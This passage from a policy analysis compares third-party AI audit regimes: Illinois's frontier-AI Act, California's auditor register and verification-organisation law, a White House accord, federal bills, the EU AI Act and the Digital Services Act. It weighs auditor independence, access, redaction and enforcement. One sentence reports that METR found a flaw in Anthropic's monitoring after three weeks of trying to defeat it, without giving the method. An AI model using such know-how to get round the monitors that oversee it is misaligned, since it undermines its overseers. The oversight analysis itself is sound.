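The developer writes the plan, so the auditor largely checks the developer against its own promises. A cautious developer that promises monthly tests and misses one will have a deviation in its audit report, while a rival that promises one test a year may have none. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether either schedule is adequate. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness.

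Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. A shareholding clearly breaks this rule, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue over whether free computing credits or a large consulting contract count. The Act also doesn't expressly stop a consultant who wrote the developer's safety plan from auditing it. It does require the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and accountants' standards restrict this kind of self-review, but a research group that has never worked under them might not expect them to apply to it.

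Under the Act, auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, in unredacted form. The Act does not mention interviews or direct use of the models, although METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by spending three weeks trying to defeat the system. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are understandable for material that a rival could steal, but an auditor who can't keep notes can't compile a record for someone else to recheck.

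Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain each redaction as far as it can. The auditor need not say whether its conclusions depend on the redacted passages. State officials may also ask for the report, but the developer can redact their copy on the same grounds. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain full copies sometimes.

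The state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan, for a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in scope and trivial for the largest. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work or issues a false report.

Developers may have trouble finding qualified auditors. In its client advisory *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Cooley, another law firm, warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators by exposing gaps between policy and practice. This is sound legal advice, but it also gives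 developers a reason to prefer auditors who write vaguely.

The Act lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead if Illinois officials decide that it is at least as strict, including on outside audits.

### California: a register and a voluntary badge

California has written rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, and Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

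The first law, AB 1405, sets up a public register. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an applicant supplies its name, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard audit procedure, with trade secrets removed. The state doesn't test the applicant's competence, and it must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

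The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor can't take on a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
- It can't evaluate a system or process that it helped to design, build or run.
- It can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
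- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they audited. The enacted version dropped this, so an auditor can ask the company for a job soon after signing a favourable report. The hope of a job could influence the report even if nobody mentions one until after it is signed.

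The state treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their profession's own standards. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm, and the accountancy rules are long established. But the AICPA, which writes many of those standards, has a commercial partnership with AIUC, so it has an interest in how the market for AI audits develops.

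Unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access in its report and to keep the supporting documents for ten years. The auditor's employees may report misconduct without reprisal. The report goes only to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. The state may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint and can remove it from the register, but the law does not provide for routine inspections.

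The second law, SB 813, creates an official status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The audited company may pay the IVO at market rates if the fee does not depend on the audit's result.

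The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help with the criteria. It must also consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", but they have no guaranteed place. Developers could dominate the working groups without breaking the Act, though the agency makes the final decision.

The first AI version of SB 813 offered developers a complete defence in injury lawsuits if a designated body had certified their system, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later draft softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either version would have made a certificate so valuable that companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted version, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not accept it as conclusive. This removes much of the incentive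 to seek a lenient certifier, but also most of the reason to hire an IVO at all.

Under the two California laws, auditors must register to carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers, but registration involves no assessment. IVO status will involve an assessment of expertise, but it is optional. The laws therefore stop short of the "state licensing process for IVOs" described in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave evidence on the bills.

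OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws but said they would prefer national rules, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was building an auditing system before technical standards were ready. That objection is reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it is weaker against the conflict-of-interest rules, because barring auditors from auditing their own work doesn't require technical standards.

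Virginia may go further. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027. For now, HB 797 imposes no duties on auditors or developers.

### The White House accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) announced an accord on "super intelligence". The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

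The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

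A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, and Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. The companies are also to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is odd because the auditors would presumably check those standards. An auditor could usefully spend the month criticising the drafts, but it might then have to judge standards it had helped to write.

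Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. OpenAI might name one of the four evaluators it already works with and Anthropic might name METR, while another company could hire an accounting firm to confirm that it has a safety team. The December commitments also don't mention access to models or publication of results, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. Desai's firm sells assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gaps are plain from the text of the commitments.

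The government has no penalty for a company that breaks the accord. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements, so a company that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor might be open to action, but a company with a weak auditor could make the same claim truthfully.

The accord applies to some companies sooner than any state law. Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, and a developer's first contract under the accord could reveal practical problems, such as how to share model data securely, in time to fix them.

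### Bills in Congress

Federal proposals range from hiring private auditors to sending in government staff. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, a California Republican, includes a part on independent verification. Its general definition of AI covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. That would include an email filter, so the number of auditors needed will depend heavily on how small a subset of these systems must be verified.

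In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to have third-party audits. According to MLex, that version would also have overridden state laws that put new duties on developers in the same area. This could have eliminated Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

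The same article describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. A developer could not choose these evaluators, dismiss them or withhold their fee. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they would not need the developer's invitation. Like any state-funded auditor, they would be open to political pressure through their budget. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

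Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act has become law. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills again.

### Certifiers and platform auditors in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, the same kind of certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. A national authority designates each body and can suspend or withdraw the designation. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design, market or use such systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and it must normally carry liability insurance. The ban on ties to competitors goes further than the American laws, which mainly guard against auditors favouring their client.

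The company chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment, but the Act makes it harder to shop around. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. A company could still apply first to the body it expects to be most lenient.

Notified bodies get the technical documents and, where relevant, full access to the data used to train and test the system. They can ask for the model itself only if other methods have proved insufficient. After granting a certificate, they must carry out periodic audits and may retest the system. The Act doesn't mention surprise visits, which could have exposed PIP's fraud.

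The EU AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, credit scoring systems and exam software, assess their own compliance. It requires assessment by a notified body mainly for products such as medical devices that already needed one, and for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the maker has not fully applied official standards. An employer in New York City must get an outside audit, though a narrow one, for a hiring tool that its maker could assess alone in the EU.

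An amendment in July delayed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI systems built into regulated products, which include most of the systems that need a notified body.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may also fail to find one because it offers poor access or an impractical timetable. Illinois has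 no such exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined to sign when it came out.

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most developed rules on the auditor's relationship with its client. Article 37 requires a yearly audit, at the company's expense, of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This requirement applies to an AI service only if it qualifies as such a platform or search engine or is part of one. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

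The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer its questions and avoid undue influence. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and explains anything it could not check. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond. It must later publish the report and its response, though it may remove confidential material. The European Commission receives the full versions and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

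The Act has no licensing system for these auditors and no penalties for them. A platform can replace its auditor after a negative opinion. One firm can also keep the same client for ten years, which is long compared with the three years Gujarat allows its pollution auditors.

### Which of New York's faults the newer laws repair

Illinois has resolved the uncertainty about who must comply. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a statement with the state, which will publish their names. Once the audits begin, a journalist can compare the list with the companies' websites and see which have posted nothing. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it has used, but only a few companies are near the threshold. In New York, thousands of employers can decide in private that the law there does not apply to them.

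Illinois and the Digital Services Act give auditors better access to evidence than California does. California instead requires auditors to report what they could not see, which alerts anyone with access to the report to those gaps.

Laws differ in how they restrict ties between auditors and the companies they audit. California, New York and the EU bar consultants from checking their own work, while Illinois leaves this to general auditing standards. California forbids auditors from seeking a job with the company they are auditing during the audit but allows it immediately afterwards. The 12-month promise in the EU's Digital Services Act applies to selling services and doesn't stop an individual auditor from taking a job with the audited company.

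The new laws do much less about enforcement. California's agency will depend on complaints about auditors, as New York's department did on complaints about employers. It is unlikely to receive many, because the findings usually stay with the audited company and most people who might complain will never see them. Illinois receives every report in redacted form, but the Act does not require anyone to repeat an auditor's work or inspect the auditor's files.

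Illinois could pay for such checks through the fee that large frontier developers must already pay the state to share the cost of administering the Act. No company can avoid this fee by changing auditors. Suppose the fee covered ten developers and the state spent $4 million a year on a second team to repeat parts of two randomly chosen audits. Each developer would owe $400,000, or 0.08% of revenue for the smallest. Each audit would have a one-in-five chance of a backcheck, the same rate as in the Gujarat experiment. The legislature would probably have to amend the Act to authorise these checks and add a penalty for auditors who fail them.
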